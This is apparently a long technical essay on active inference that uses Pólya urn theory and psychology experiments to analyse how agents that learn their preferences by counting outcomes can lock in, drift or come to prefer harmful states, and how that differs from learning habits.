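Critics of the free-energy theory have long objected that, if living things act to minimise surprise, they should find a dark, silent room and stay there, since nothing surprising would happen. Animals do not live like this, so the critics conclude that the theory is wrong or that it leaves out whatever makes animals go outside.

The usual reply is that surprise is relative to a model. A creature that expects light, food and company would be very surprised to find itself in permanent darkness, however monotonous. Its preference distribution, C, gives a low probability to the outcome "dark". This reply assumes the creature already expects a varied world, perhaps because it inherited that expectation. An agent that learns its C from experience might not acquire the same expectation.

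We can put numbers on this with the formula for expected free energy. In a perfectly dark and silent room, the agent knows exactly what it will observe, so there is no ambiguity. The risk of staying for another step is simply

G(stay) = −ln P(dark|C)

and everything depends on how much probability the agent's preferences give to darkness.

Suppose there are ten possible outcomes, darkness and nine that occur outside, and the agent has a count of 1 for each, so its preferences are flat. At any step outside, the nine outcomes are equally likely, and they vary only because the agent is unsure which state it will be in. A step in the dark then has a G of ln 10, or 2.30, and a step outside has a G of 0.11, so the agent goes out. The reply holds so far, and the agent doesn't even need an inherited preference for light.

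If we now lock the agent in the dark room for 200 steps and let it count what it observes, its preferred probability for darkness rises to 201/210, and the G of staying falls to 0.04. Leaving aside anything the agent might learn about its model's parameters, G cannot fall below 0, because neither risk nor ambiguity can be negative. Staying is therefore close to the best possible plan. The G of going outside has risen to 3.15, so the agent will stay even if somebody unlocks the door.

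The agent's preference between the two plans reverses well before step 200. The plans score equally after only eight steps, when darkness has a count of 9 and each other outcome still has a count of 1.

If the agent inherits starting counts of 1,000 for each outcome, as though it had already lived through thousands of varied steps, the two plans score equally after 8,000 steps in the dark instead of eight. This number grows in proportion to the starting counts, but it stays finite as long as the agent keeps learning.

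A defender of the theory could answer that a real animal in a dark room gets hungry. This is a better reply than saying that creatures expect variety, because an animal can avoid hunger without preferring change in general. If its preferences give hunger a low probability, it will leave the room to find food. The agents in these simulations had no hunger signal, and adding one would not be enough if they learned their preference about it by the same rule. An agent that went hungry for long enough would raise its count for hunger and come to prefer it. The reply therefore works only if experience cannot revise the preference against hunger, or can revise it only very slowly.

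Another possible answer is curiosity. An agent that minimizes expected free energy favors plans it would learn from, and it would learn little in a room where every step is the same. Sajid and colleagues also link darkness with ambiguity, since visual cues in a well-lit place make it easier for an agent to tell where it is. That applies to ordinary darkness, where an agent may hear a noise and be unable to tell what made it, but not to a perfectly uniform room, where it can predict every observation exactly.

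Curiosity makes agents explore, but it runs out as they come to know a fixed world, while their preference for a familiar outcome keeps growing. The agent that learned only the likelihood kept finding new routes across the lake. The agent that also learned its preferences was just as curious, but by the fifth trial it went straight to its hiding place. In the ten-outcome example, once the agent can predict exactly what each step outside will bring, a step outside carries a penalty of 2.30 under flat preferences, the same as a step in the dark. Visiting the nine outcomes in a fixed order is no better, because the agent compares predictions with preferences one step at a time and gets no credit for variety over the whole plan, so a single step in the dark is enough to make it favor the dark.

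The reply still has some force for an agent with a varied past. If the agent in the example spends 198 steps outside before being shut in, and sees each of the nine outcomes 22 times, each outcome has a count of 23 when the confinement begins. As long as the outside remains unpredictable, the agent then has to spend 206 steps in the dark before it rates staying as highly as leaving. Its preference for a varied world therefore lasts about as long in confinement as the time it had spent outside.

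## Do learned preferences settle, or do they keep drifting?

An agent that learns its preferences by counting the outcomes it observes is in a feedback loop, because those preferences influence which outcomes it seeks. On the small frozen lake, this loop led some agents to the hole and others to the Frisbee.

Probability theorists have studied such loops since the 1920s, using urns of coloured balls as a model. Their theorems apply to active inference only if the agent is much simpler than the ones in the simulations. If that simple agent never forgets, its preferences always settle, though chance often determines what they settle on. If it forgets, its preferences may lock in completely or drift forever, depending on what its counts fade towards.

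### Turning the agent into an urn

Suppose each of the agent's plans lasts one step and produces one outcome with certainty, and leave aside anything the agent might learn from it. The ambiguity is then zero, and the risk of the plan that produces outcome i is −ln C_i, so

G(i) = −ln C_i = −ln(c_i/c_0)

where c_i is the outcome's count and c_0 is the total. Putting this into the rule for choosing plans gives

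P(i) ∝ exp(−γG(i)) = C_i^γ ∝ c_i^γ

The total cancels because it is the same for every outcome. The agent chooses each outcome with probability proportional to its count raised to the power γ, where γ is the policy precision. It then adds 1 to the chosen outcome's count.

If one of two outcomes has 60% of the counts, an agent with γ = 1 chooses it 60% of the time, so on average the outcome's share of the counts stays the same. With γ = 2, the agent chooses it 69% of the time and its share tends to rise. With γ = 0.5, the agent chooses it 55% of the time and its share tends to fall.

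### Precision of exactly 1

At γ = 1 the agent behaves exactly like Pólya's urn. Someone draws a ball at random from an urn of red and black balls, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this indefinitely. *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* (Pemantle, 2007) explains that the share of red balls always converges to a limit, but the limit is random. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, the limit is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

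The order of the agent's choices doesn't affect their probability. Starting from counts of 1 and 1, the agent chooses A, A, B with probability 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12. The probability of A, B, A is 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4, which is also 1/12, and B, A, A has the same probability. The total probability of two A's in three choices is therefore 1/4, as it is for zero, one or three A's. In general, after n choices, each number of A's from 0 to n has probability 1/(n + 1).

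A theorem of de Finetti implies that a sequence with this property is statistically identical to one produced by drawing a number p at random between 0 and 1, then choosing A with probability p every time. An observer who saw only the choices couldn't tell whether the agent had acquired its preference along the way or had started with a fixed one picked at random.

The result is similar if the agent uses expected logarithms instead of the logarithm of the mean. Each outcome's weight is then roughly its count minus a half, so early choices reinforce themselves more, and the chance of repeating the first choice rises from 67% to 73%. Gottfried and Grosskinsky (2023), in *Asymptotics of generalized Pólya urns with non-linear feedback*, show that the final shares are still random whenever an outcome's weight grows in proportion to its count in the long run, as it does here.

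### Lock-in above 1

When γ is greater than 1, the agent eventually settles on one outcome and never chooses another, which is called lock-in. Economists use the term more broadly for random limits of this kind. In the 1980s W. Brian Arthur used urn models to explain how one technology, such as VHS videotape, can take over a market without being better than its rival.

A proof by Herman Rubin, which Pemantle describes, gives each outcome its own alarm clock. When the outcome's count is k, the clock takes 1/k^γ units of time on average to ring again, and each ring adds one to the count. The order in which the clocks ring then has the same probabilities as the order of the agent's choices. The average time a clock needs to ring infinitely often is

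1/1^γ + 1/2^γ + 1/3^γ + …

which is infinite for γ = 1 but finite for any larger γ (about 1.64 for γ = 2). So above 1, some clock rings infinitely often within a finite time, when the others have rung only a finite number of times. Its outcome wins.

Lock-in can be almost immediate. Starting from counts of 1 and 1, an agent with γ = 2 has a 54% chance of repeating its first choice forever. At γ = 16, the default in the pymdp library, the chance that a preference-learning agent would ever choose anything else is about 1 in 65,000. If the agent always takes the plan with the lowest G, as Pepper does, the first observation fixes its choice permanently. With Thompson sampling, which plans using random draws, the chance that the first choice lasts forever falls to 58%.

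When γ is only slightly above 1, lock-in can take extremely long. *The Onset of Dominance in Balls-in-Bins Processes with Feedback* shows that, with two outcomes, the probability that the losing outcome occurs more than n times is proportional to 1/n^(γ − 1) for large n. With γ = 1.1, halving this probability requires an n about 1,000 times as large. Gottfried and Großkinsky (2024), in *Tails of explosive birth processes and applications to non-linear Pólya urns*, extend the result to any finite number of outcomes.

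The starting counts also matter here. In one result that Gottfried and Grosskinsky review, two outcomes start with large, nearly equal counts. For γ = 2, an outcome that leads 104 to 96 has about an 84% chance of taking over. A designer who gives a goal a clear majority at the start can therefore expect a high-precision agent's own choices to strengthen that goal.

### Evening out below 1

With γ below 1, the agent chooses the leading outcome less often than its share of the counts, so the shares drift towards equality. The starting counts affect how long this takes but not where the shares end up. For γ between 0.5 and 1, the distance from equal shares shrinks in proportion to 1/n^(1 − γ). At γ = 0.9, it again takes about 1,000 times as many observations to halve that distance. Agents with precisions of 0.9, 1 and 1.1 would therefore look much alike in any simulation of ordinary length,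 even though their shares behave very differently in the long run.

In this range the ranking of the outcomes also settles. Gottfried and Grosskinsky report that the top-ranked outcome changes only a finite number of times when γ is above 0.5. Such an agent eventually keeps the same favourite, although its preference for that outcome continues to weaken.

### Chosen and imposed outcomes

In the cases so far, the agent has chosen everything it observes. But many observations are imposed, meaning they happen regardless of what the agent prefers. The counting rule treats them the same way, but they affect preferences differently.

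Suppose a designer gives an agent a 90% preference for outcome A over outcome B. The designer could set this preference with counts of 9 and 1 or with counts of 900 and 100. Two agents that differ only in this way behave identically at first, because their choices depend only on the ratio. The next table compares what happens to them when each observation adds one count.

| | Counts 9 and 1 | Counts 900 and 100 |
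|---|---|---|
| Preference for A after 100 imposed observations of B | 8% | 82% |
| Imposed observations of B that bring A down to 50% | 8 | 800 |
| Average final preference for A under free choice, γ = 1 | 90% | 90% |
| Standard deviation of the final preference | 0.09 | 0.0095 |
| Chance that it ends below 80% | 13% | negligible |

The higher the total count c_0, the more slowly the preference changes. One observation can move the share by at most 1/(c_0 + 1), so the agent with 1,000 counts changes about a hundredth as fast as the one with 10. The effect of the total count depends on its size relative to the learning rate, which is the number of counts each observation adds. If each observation added 10 counts, an agent that started with 9 and 1 would behave like one with 0.9 and 0.1, and the standard deviation of its final preference would rise to 0.21.

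At γ = 1, free choice doesn't change the average share of A across agents. If A's share is x, the expected share after the next choice is (c_A + x)/(c_0 + 1), which equals x. Individual agents still drift apart, but a researcher who tracked only the average of a large group would miss it. Among agents that start with counts of 9 for A and 1 for B, about 1 in 500 ends up preferring B.

Real agents choose some outcomes and have others imposed on them. Suppose B is imposed on a fraction ε of the steps and the agent chooses freely at γ = 1 on the rest. The expected change in A's share is then always negative and proportional to ε. In the long run A's share falls to zero, however small ε is. Pemantle describes a similar result for an urn that Bernard Friedman studied. Even if each draw adds 1,000 balls of the colour drawn and only 1 of the other, the shares eventually become equal.

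The drift away from A can be very slow. The expected share of A shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/c_0^ε as the total count c_0 grows. If B is imposed on one step in ten, an agent with counts of 9 and 1 takes about 10,000 steps to go from 90% to an average of 45%, and an agent with counts of 900 and 100 takes about a million. If B is imposed on one step in a hundred, the total has to grow by a factor of 2^100 for the same drop, which will never happen in practice.

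An agent with high precision can keep a preference permanently despite imposed outcomes, whether it acquired that preference by accident or someone instilled it deliberately. At γ = 16, an agent that prefers A will choose it at almost every opportunity. If B is imposed on 40% of the steps, A's share of outcomes can settle at about 60%. A stable preference for A remains possible unless B is imposed on more than about 43% of the steps.

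### What forgetting does

Forgetting might prevent lock-in by keeping the counts small and the agent open to new evidence, but whether it does depends on the value towards which the counts decay.

If an agent with γ = 1 loses 1% of every count at each step before it adds the new observation, its total settles at about 100, so each observation keeps moving the shares by about 1%. In the ordinary Pólya urn, the steps shrink over time, which lets the share come to rest anywhere. Because the steps here don't shrink, the share can come to rest only at 0 or 1.

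This follows from a theorem about an urn in which the number of balls added varies over time. Shrinking all the old counts has the same effect on the shares as keeping them and giving each new observation more weight. Pemantle shows that the share is certain to end at 0 or 1 if and only if the squared ratios of each addition to the total before it have an infinite sum. With constant forgetting, the ratio tends to a positive constant, so the sum is infinite and lock-in is certain.

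An outcome that the agent stops choosing keeps losing counts, so the agent becomes ever less likely to choose it again. In the example, its log preference falls by about 0.01 nats relative to the favourite at every step, without limit. Lock-in is slow, though. Once the total is near 100, the average of x(1 − x), which measures how far the agents are from lock-in, halves about every 6,900 steps. If the agents forget 10% per step, this average halves about every 69 steps.

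The average share still doesn't change at γ = 1, so the probability that an outcome wins equals its initial share. An agent with a 90% preference for A therefore has a 10% chance of losing that preference completely. Without forgetting, an agent with counts of 9 and 1 had only a 0.2% chance of even coming to prefer B. Starting with 900 and 100 no longer helps, because the agent forgets the extra counts too.

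If the counts decay towards a positive starting value, the result is completely different. Aletti and Crimaldi (2019), in *The Rescaled Pólya Urn*, analyse an urn with a permanent base of balls of each colour and a further stock that decays. In the agent's terms, each count is

c_i = b_i + B_i, with B_i ← λB_i + αo_i

where b_i is the base, B_i is what remains of past observations, and λ is the fraction that survives each step. They prove that, for λ below 1, the shares never settle. They fluctuate around the base shares, and over the long run the agent observes each outcome in proportion to its base.

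How far the preference wanders depends on the size of the base. Suppose again that γ = 1 and the agent forgets 1% per step. Calculating the variance of this process gives the following results.

| Base counts | Long-run average preference for A | Typical deviation | Steps for a deviation to fade to about a third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 50% | 0.22 | 5,100 |
| 9 and 1 | 90% | 0.06 | 1,100 |
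| 900 and 100 | 90% | 0.002 | 110 |

The agent with a base of 1 and 1 is the clearest case of endless goal drift. It acquires a favourite, acts on it for thousands of steps, then loses it and acquires another that its earlier preferences don't determine. With a large base, the preference barely changes, so the agent has effectively stopped learning preferences.

The theorem on the rescaled urn covers only γ = 1. At higher precision, an agent can be stuck in practice even with a positive base. If its base is 1 for both A and B and it has been choosing A for a long time, its counts are about 101 for A and 1 for B. At γ = 16, the chance that it chooses B next is about 1 in 10^32.

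### Long plans and traps

The simulated agents plan several steps ahead, which raises their effective precision. If a plan leads to the same outcome for H steps, the agent sums −ln C_i over those steps, and its probability of choosing the plan becomes proportional to c_i^(Hγ). Lock-in then requires only Hγ > 1.

On the small lake, the 12 steps at the destination give an agent with γ = 1 an exponent of 12. If the agent already knows the map and curiosity plays no part, a single fall into the hole is almost certain to lock in a preference for the hole. In the runs of Sajid and colleagues, the hole-seeking and Frisbee-seeking agents each seem to have locked in on whatever they encountered first.

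Outcomes also differ in how long they hold the agent. Suppose the agent pools its counts and chooses in proportion to them, but one outcome holds it long enough to add 12 counts each time it is chosen, while another adds only 1. Which outcome comes to dominate is then no longer random. If an urn gains *a* red balls after each red draw and *b* black balls after each black draw, with *a* greater than *b*, the red count grows like the black count raised to the power *a*/*b*, according to a theorem in Pemantle's survey. Red's share therefore approaches 100% from any starting counts. Similarly, a preference-learning agent of this kind drifts towards the outcome that holds it longest, such as falling into a hole with no exit.

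Updating the counts after each episode rather than each step should matter less. Sidorova (2018), in *Time-dependent balls and bins model with positive feedback*, studied an urn that receives many balls at once, all drawn with the same probabilities. When the exponent is above 1, one colour still gets all but a negligible share of the balls, and at exactly 1 every colour keeps a substantial share. However, the balls in each batch are drawn independently, while observations within an episode depend on each other.

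### Partial control and changing worlds

Feedback is weaker when an agent's actions sometimes fail. Suppose there are two plans, and each produces its intended outcome 80% of the time and the other outcome 20% of the time. The difference between their scores shrinks to 0.6 times the difference in log preferences, and the failures work like imposed outcomes. The agent develops a lasting favourite only if γ is above 1/0.6², or about 2.8, and that favourite can't get more than 80% of the counts. At lower values of γ, the agent's preferences even out.

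Limited movement can have the opposite effect. Pemantle describes a walker that moves at each step to a neighbouring place, with probability proportional to one plus the number of earlier visits there. This is the rule for γ = 1, except that the walker can choose only among neighbouring places. On an infinite line, it ends up confined to a finite number of places, as the title *Vertex-reinforced random walk on Z visits finitely many states* indicates. An agent free to choose among a few outcomes at γ = 1 would keep returning to all of them.

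The Pepper agents on a constant map behaved somewhat like this walker. Sajid and colleagues report that the agents stayed within a small patch of the large lake, and one representative agent kept adding counts to the same latent category, number 25. This could be because the planner always takes the best-scoring plan, because an agent on a fixed map can keep returning to the same states, or both.

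On a map that changed at every step, the agents kept two favourite places, which can't happen in the simple urn when γ is above 1. The agents started each episode in a different location and went to whichever favourite was closer, so both places continued to gain counts. The urn has no distances, and every outcome is available at every step.

A changing map also gives the agent less control over what it observes. The more its observations depend on the map rather than its actions, the more its preferences match how often each observation occurs in the environment. Flat preferences in a volatile world may therefore reflect varied observations more than a loss of earlier goals.

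The forgetting experiment comes closest to a direct comparison. When Pepper discarded old counts after five episodes, an agent on a constant map gradually shifted its preference from category 24 to category 11. The entropy of the preferences stayed at about 0.5 nats on both constant and volatile maps, which for two categories would mean a split of roughly 80 to 20. This behaviour resembles the wandering of an urn with a positive base, because discarding counts moves the agent back towards its starting values rather than towards zero. The resemblance is only qualitative, because Pepper removes counts in blocks and doesn't choose in proportion to them.

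Giving the simple agent the curiosity bonus for learning about its own preferences has the same effect as adding a half to each of its counts. At γ = 1 this lowers the chance of repeating the first choice from 67% to 62%, but it doesn't change the long-run behaviour for any γ. Curiosity about the world can have a much larger effect while it lasts, and what the agent observes while exploring determines the counts it starts from once that curiosity runs out.

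The theorems assume that the precision γ is constant, but in some active inference models γ rises when new observations improve the agent's prospects. Such an agent could start below the lock-in threshold and cross it after a run of preferred outcomes.

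## Is what an agent usually observes good evidence of what it wants?

An agent's usual observations are good evidence of what it wants only if the agent had some influence over them. The counting rule ignores this condition and treats every observation as a sample from the agent's preferred distribution, C. Under that assumption, adding a count for each observation is exactly what Bayes' rule requires. When the assumption is false, adding counts can make the agent want whatever happens to it.

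### Free choice and no choice

Suppose an agent has fixed preferences of 60% for outcome A and 40% for outcome B, and can bring about either one with certainty at any step. At a policy precision γ of 1, it chooses each outcome with a probability equal to its preference, so its observations are samples from its preference distribution, C. An observer who counted them would eventually arrive at 60% and 40%.

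At other precisions, counting choices gives the wrong answer even though every choice is free. With γ = 16, the agent picks A 99.8% of the time, and the observer would conclude that it hardly cares for B. The observed ratio of A to B is the preferred ratio raised to the power γ, so an observer who knows γ can divide the logarithm of the observed ratio by γ to get the true difference in log preference.

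Outcomes are also good evidence of what someone wants when that person already has a goal and knows how to reach it. Shin, Kim and Hwang (*Prior Preference Learning from Experts*, 2021) propose that an active inference agent learn its preferences from experts. They relate this to inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from observed behaviour. The expert's preferences exist before the learning starts, so the learner can get them right or wrong.

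By contrast, the agent that fell into a hole it couldn't leave should learn nothing about its preferences from observing the hole. Bayes' rule multiplies the plausibility of each candidate list of preferences by the probability that an agent with those preferences would have made the observation. Inside the hole, every plan leads to the hole signal, so an agent would observe it with probability 1 whether it loved holes or hated them. The counting rule instead multiplies the plausibility of each list by the preference that list gives to the hole.

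If the lake agent pooled its counts, its 12 time steps in the hole would make it prefer the hole to the Frisbee by ln 13, or 2.6 nats. Only the step on which it entered the hole could reflect a choice, and that would justify at most one count, or 0.7 nats. Even one count is too many if the agent didn't know what was on the square, because a move made out of curiosity is no evidence that the agent likes what it finds.

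Pepper has the same problem. Sajid and colleagues drop the conditioning on the agent's plan when the agent learns preferences, so the update can't reflect whether another plan would have led somewhere else.

### The case for the hole-seeker

Sajid and colleagues would reject the claim that the lake agent made a mistake. In their account, preferences describe how an agent wishes to behave, and the agent learns them from experience. The lake agent started with flat preferences, so it had no earlier wish to misread and was learning what sort of creature it is. Its ultimate goal is to "maintain a coherent phenotype and persist over time" (a phenotype is roughly an organism's characteristic form and way of life). An agent that reliably goes to the hole and stays there meets that goal, and a critic who calls it a failure is judging it by the game designer's reward.

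They also argue that the usual notion of reward is circular. A person goes to a café because coffee is rewarding, and coffee counts as rewarding because people go to cafés to get it. Rewards are also hard to specify. They ask whether an agent controlling a thermostat should get a positive reward only for turning on the heating in winter. If preferences belong to the agent rather than its environment, the same outcome can be good for one creature and bad for another, or good for the same creature only at some times.

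The case is stronger for animals, because one whose body temperature strayed far from 37 degrees would have died and stopped observing anything. What a living animal has usually observed must therefore be compatible with its survival, at least so far, and copying those frequencies into C is an easy way to find a life it can sustain. But survival only rules out conditions that kill quickly. An animal can survive hunger, captivity and chronic pain for a while, so C can come to include these too.

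The claim that the agent had no earlier wish to misread also has a problem, because it implies that the agent had nothing to infer. Bayesian inference estimates a quantity that already has a value before the evidence arrives. Learning about the world meets this condition. *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (2020) describes agents whose preferences over observations are set in advance and which learn, by counting, which states produce those observations. For such an agent, 12 sightings of the hole signal on square 6 are excellent evidence about square 6. The paper also explains how this learning can go wrong, since an agent that misjudges which state it is in adds its counts in the wrong place. A preference count cannot be misplaced in this way, because nothing determines what the right preferences would have been.

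Sajid and colleagues, who use the phrase "preference formation", could answer that the agent forms its preferences instead of discovering them. But they would then need another reason for forming preferences this way, because Bayes' rule would no longer justify it.

### When wanting becomes expecting

The counting rule revises desires to fit the world, as one would usually revise beliefs. When a desire doesn't fit the world, the usual remedy is to change the world.

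Suppose an animal prefers to be comfortable 90% of the time and in pain 10% of the time, but an injury puts it in pain 90% of the time. If its preferences are fixed, the risk term of expected free energy is 1.76 nats per step, and a treatment that reversed the proportions would reduce it to zero. If the animal instead learns its preferences by counting its observations, its preference distribution C moves towards 90% pain. The risk of its present life then approaches zero, while the risk of life with the treatment approaches 1.76 nats. Based on risk alone, the animal would come to refuse the treatment.

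If an agent learns to prefer what it usually observes, a bad outcome counts as a failure only until the agent gets used to it. When the agent cannot control outcomes, its predictions and preferences both come to match how often those outcomes occur. The Pepper paper describes preferences as "the outcomes the agent expects its plans to secure", which leaves little room for an agent to expect one thing and want another. Sajid and colleagues found the notion of reward circular, and learned preferences have a similar problem, because the agent prefers what it usually observes and then seeks out what it prefers.

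Their own standard of success doesn't solve this, because the injured animal that refuses treatment would meet it, while an agent that keeps changing its goals would not. One remedy is to fix some preferences, such as the one against pain, so that learning can't change them. Another is to let the agent keep learning what it wants, but only from what it chose.

### Learning from choices

An agent that learns from its choices has to ask how probable each choice was, given what else it could have done. If each option leads to one certain outcome, the probability of choosing outcome i from a set of options S is

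P(i | S, C) = C_i^γ / (sum of C_j^γ over all options j in S)

and the agent uses this as the likelihood in Bayes' rule. With only one option the fraction is 1, so the agent learns nothing. With every outcome on offer and γ = 1, the fraction is simply C_i, which gives the counting rule. Counting is thus the special case in which the agent can always have anything.

The two rules can give opposite preferences for the same observations. Suppose a canteen serves only fish on five days of the week and offers fish or pasta on the other two. A diner eats the fish on the five days and chooses pasta on the other two. If the counts for fish and pasta both start at 1, the counting rule gives 6 for fish and 3 for pasta, a two-to-one preference for fish. Learning from choices at γ = 1 gives 1 for fish and 3 for pasta, a three-to-one preference for pasta.

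This second rule is harder to apply because the agent has to track which options it believed it had and account for choices it made out of curiosity, by using its full expected free energy in the likelihood. When there are more than two outcomes and the options vary, the posterior is generally no longer a Dirichlet distribution, so the agent can't learn by simply adding counts.

The rule also doesn't remove the feedback between choices and preferences, although it weakens that feedback at high precision. For the simple one-step agent, correcting the inference for γ cancels the exponent γ in the rule for choosing, so the agent behaves roughly like Pólya's urn at any precision. Chance still determines its preferences, but they settle on some mixture of outcomes instead of locking in on one.

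Long before active inference, the psychologist Daryl Bem proposed something similar for people. In 1965 he suggested that people learn about their own attitudes partly by observing their behaviour and the circumstances in which it occurs, according to EBSCO's reference article *Self-perception theory (SPT)*. The theory applies only to the extent that people's internal cues are "weak, ambiguous, or uninterpretable" (quoted in Greenwald, 1975). The simulated agent is in a similar position because its low starting counts give it almost nothing to go on except what it observes.

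The mention of circumstances matters most here. *Does choice change preferences?* (Alós-Ferrer and Granic, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who can't decide whether she likes a shampoo. She remembers buying it before, infers that she must have had a good reason, and buys it again. But she may have forgotten that she was in a hurry that day, or that the shampoo was on special offer. A table of Dirichlet counts doesn't record the circumstances, so if the lake agent later learned that it had been unable to leave the hole, it couldn't tell which counts to remove.

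In *Rationalization is rational*, Cushman (2020) goes further than Bem, arguing that people who explain their actions after the fact often create beliefs and desires they didn't have before, and that this can be useful. His example is an infant who crawls to a high place and pulls back from the edge by instinct. The infant neither believes that heights are dangerous nor wants to avoid them. But if it asks which beliefs and desires would have made pulling back sensible, it arrives at good ones, because natural selection has shaped the instinct.

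Cushman's argument depends on where the action came from, so it may not support the hole-seeker, even though the hole-seeker also acquires a desire that no part of it held before. He points out that rationalization would do harm if people acted only from sound reasoning or by mistake. Someone who wants cookies, knows they are in the kitchen and walks into the living room by mistake shouldn't conclude that they never wanted cookies. Rationalization helps only because instincts, habits and social norms also influence what people do, and these carry information that conscious reasoning lacks.

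The lake agent has no instincts or social norms. When it learns only its preferences and already knows the lake, its choices come from its current preferences, its curiosity and chance. Its current preferences are already recorded in its counts, and neither curiosity nor chance is evidence of what is good for it. So by Cushman's own reasoning, it gains nothing by treating its behaviour as evidence.

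Even people may benefit from rationalization without learning the truth. In a reply to Cushman, Thomas and Sarnecka argue that it sometimes improves people's decisions by making their beliefs about the world less accurate.

### What repetition does to people

The closest human parallel to the counting rule is the mere exposure effect, in which people come to like something more after encountering it repeatedly, without choosing it or gaining anything from it. *Headlines win elections*, a study of how invented news coverage affects voting, cites earlier findings that the effect is reliable after about 10 presentations but reverses for some kinds of stimulus, especially at 30 or more. A meta-analysis of 268 exposure curves from 81 articles also found that liking tends to rise and then fall for things people saw, but not for things they heard.

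The Dirichlet counting rule predicts the rise but not the fall. With a starting count of 1, the preference for an outcome over an unseen one keeps growing, from 2.4 nats after ten observations to 3.7 nats after forty. One could add a separate process of boredom to explain the fall.

Repeated exposure also doesn't increase liking equally for everything. Delplanque, Coppin and colleagues (2015), in *The mere exposure effect depends on an odor's initial pleasantness*, had people rate a range of smells over several sessions. All the smells became more familiar, but pleasantness ratings rose only for the neutral and mildly pleasant ones. Ratings of the unpleasant and very pleasant smells didn't change.

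If a smell's initial pleasantness corresponds to its starting count, the counting rule predicts that repetition should increase pleasantness most for the most unpleasant smells, since low counts change most easily. The results fit this prediction for very pleasant smells but not for unpleasant ones. People seem to have some dislikes that this amount of repetition doesn't reduce.

### What choosing does to people

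Experiments on choice come closer to Bem's version. In the standard design, participants rate a set of items, choose between two that they rated equally, and then rate everything again. They usually rate the chosen item higher than before and the rejected one lower. For half a century, psychologists took this as evidence that choosing changes what people like.

Chen and Risen, in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, showed that ratings can spread apart after a choice even when nobody's preferences have changed. Ratings are noisy, so someone may give two items a 7 while slightly preferring one of them. They will probably choose that item and rate it higher the second time, because of a preference that the first ratings missed. Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, confirmed this with simulated participants whose true preferences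 never changed. The artefact arises because free choices are good evidence of existing preferences, and the choice-based rule relies on the same fact.

After researchers control for the artefact, a smaller effect remains. They usually measure its size with Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation.

| Evidence | Number of studies | Effect size (d) | 95% interval |
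|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier meta-analysis, artefact not removed | 18 | 0.61 | 0.55 to 0.66 |
| Izuma and Murayama, corrected designs | 4 | 0.26 | 0.10 to 0.42 |
| Enisman and colleagues, corrected designs | 43 | 0.40 | 0.32 to 0.49 |

The last row comes from *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them* (Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, 2021), which covers 43 studies with 2,191 participants in total. It found no evidence that publication bias explains the effect. Its estimate is the better of the two corrected ones because it is based on much more data.

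One experiment separates choosing an outcome from receiving it. In *Do Decisions Shape Preference?*, Sharot and colleagues asked people to choose between holiday destinations that supposedly flashed up too briefly to see. The screen showed only nonsense letters, for two thousandths of a second, so the choices couldn't reflect any existing preference. Participants still rated a destination higher after they believed they had chosen it. When a computer made the choice for them, their ratings didn't change. This fits the idea that people discount what others impose on them, which the counting rule does not do. The evidence is weak, however, because the effect reaches significance only in a one-tailed test, as Izuma and Murayama note.

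Alós-Ferrer and Granic tested whether a choice affects later choices when the reason for it is obvious. They asked people to choose between a target lottery and a second lottery that was plainly worse for some participants and plainly better for others, so almost everyone took or rejected the target as intended. Participants then chose between the target and a third lottery that was neither plainly better nor plainly worse. Across eight such choices, those who had earlier taken the targets picked them 6.05 times on average, compared with 6.02 times for those who had rejected them. The main analysis covered 586 people, and the researchers had planned the sample to detect an effect as small as d = 0.2.

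A choice-based learner would behave the same way. Anyone who prefers more money to less would take the better lottery, so taking it is no better evidence of which preferences a person has than staying in an inescapable hole is. But Bem's condition that internal cues be weak could also explain the result, since a lottery with stated prizes and probabilities leaves people less to guess about than a holiday does. *Do Choices Affect Preferences?* reports another experiment, which specifically asked participants to compare the items and also found no evidence that choosing changed their preferences.

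None of this research tests the Dirichlet rule directly. The participants already had preferences formed over a lifetime, and the experimenters measured ratings or choices, which need not correspond to log probabilities. The experimenters also chose which items people saw, so the participants' preferences could not feed back into what they observed.

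## How do learned habits differ from learned preferences?

A habit is a learned bias towards a plan, whereas a learned preference is about outcomes. An agent that has followed a plan many times may keep following it even when it no longer prefers the outcome. A commuter whose firm has moved may walk to the old office out of habit, without wanting to be there. A commuter who had grown fond of the old office would also keep going there, but would find another route if the usual street were closed.

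In active inference, preferences over outcomes are encoded in C, and habits are encoded in E, the prior over policies. An agent can learn both by counting how often it observes each outcome and follows each policy. In a stable environment, both lead the agent to repeat its past behavior.

### Counting plans instead of outcomes

To learn a habit, the agent keeps a Dirichlet count e_π for each policy π. After an episode it adds 1 to the count of the policy it followed. (If it is unsure which policy that was, it divides the 1 among the candidates.) E is the list of counts divided by their total, and its logarithm enters the choice of policy:

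P(π) ∝ exp(ln E_π − F(π) − γG(π))

Here F(π) scores how badly the policy fits what the agent has already observed in the episode. At the start of an episode the observations can't yet tell the policies apart, so F cancels and leaves

P(π) ∝ e_π × exp(−γG(π))

The policy precision γ multiplies G, through which preferences affect the choice of plan, but not the habit term. A habit therefore has to be much stronger to outweigh preferences when γ is high. Suppose G favours plan B over plan A by 2 nats. With γ = 1, the agent leans towards A if it has more than e², or about 7.4, times as many counts for A as for B. The ratio has to exceed 2,981 with γ = 4 and about 80 trillion with γ = 16, where in practice such a habit decides only between plans with nearly equal G.

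When two plans have the same expected free energy (G), the agent chooses them in proportion to their habit counts, so it behaves like Pólya's urn at any precision γ. If the agent also learns its preferences by counting, and each plan leads to its own outcome, the habit and preference counts grow together. The exponent in the simple urn model then becomes 1 + γ, which is above the threshold for lock-in whenever γ is positive.

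### Habits in a T-maze

Friston, FitzGerald and colleagues (2016), in *Active inference and learning*, simulated a rat in a T-shaped maze. The rat starts in the centre. One of the two upper arms holds a reward, and a cue in the lower arm shows which one. The rat has two moves and can't leave an upper arm once it has entered. If it doesn't know where the reward is, its best plan is to read the cue and then fetch the reward. If it does know, it should go straight to the reward, which it then gets for two time steps instead of one.

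The rat chooses among ten fixed sequences of moves and one habit, which specifies which state should follow which. It learns the habit by counting its transitions between states while it is still deliberating. A separate count, e, records how often it has selected the habit. In this paper, C stands for the habit's transitions and U for the preferences. The rat eventually favours the habit over a fixed sequence that prescribes the same moves, because the habit's learned transitions fit the rat's own behaviour more closely.

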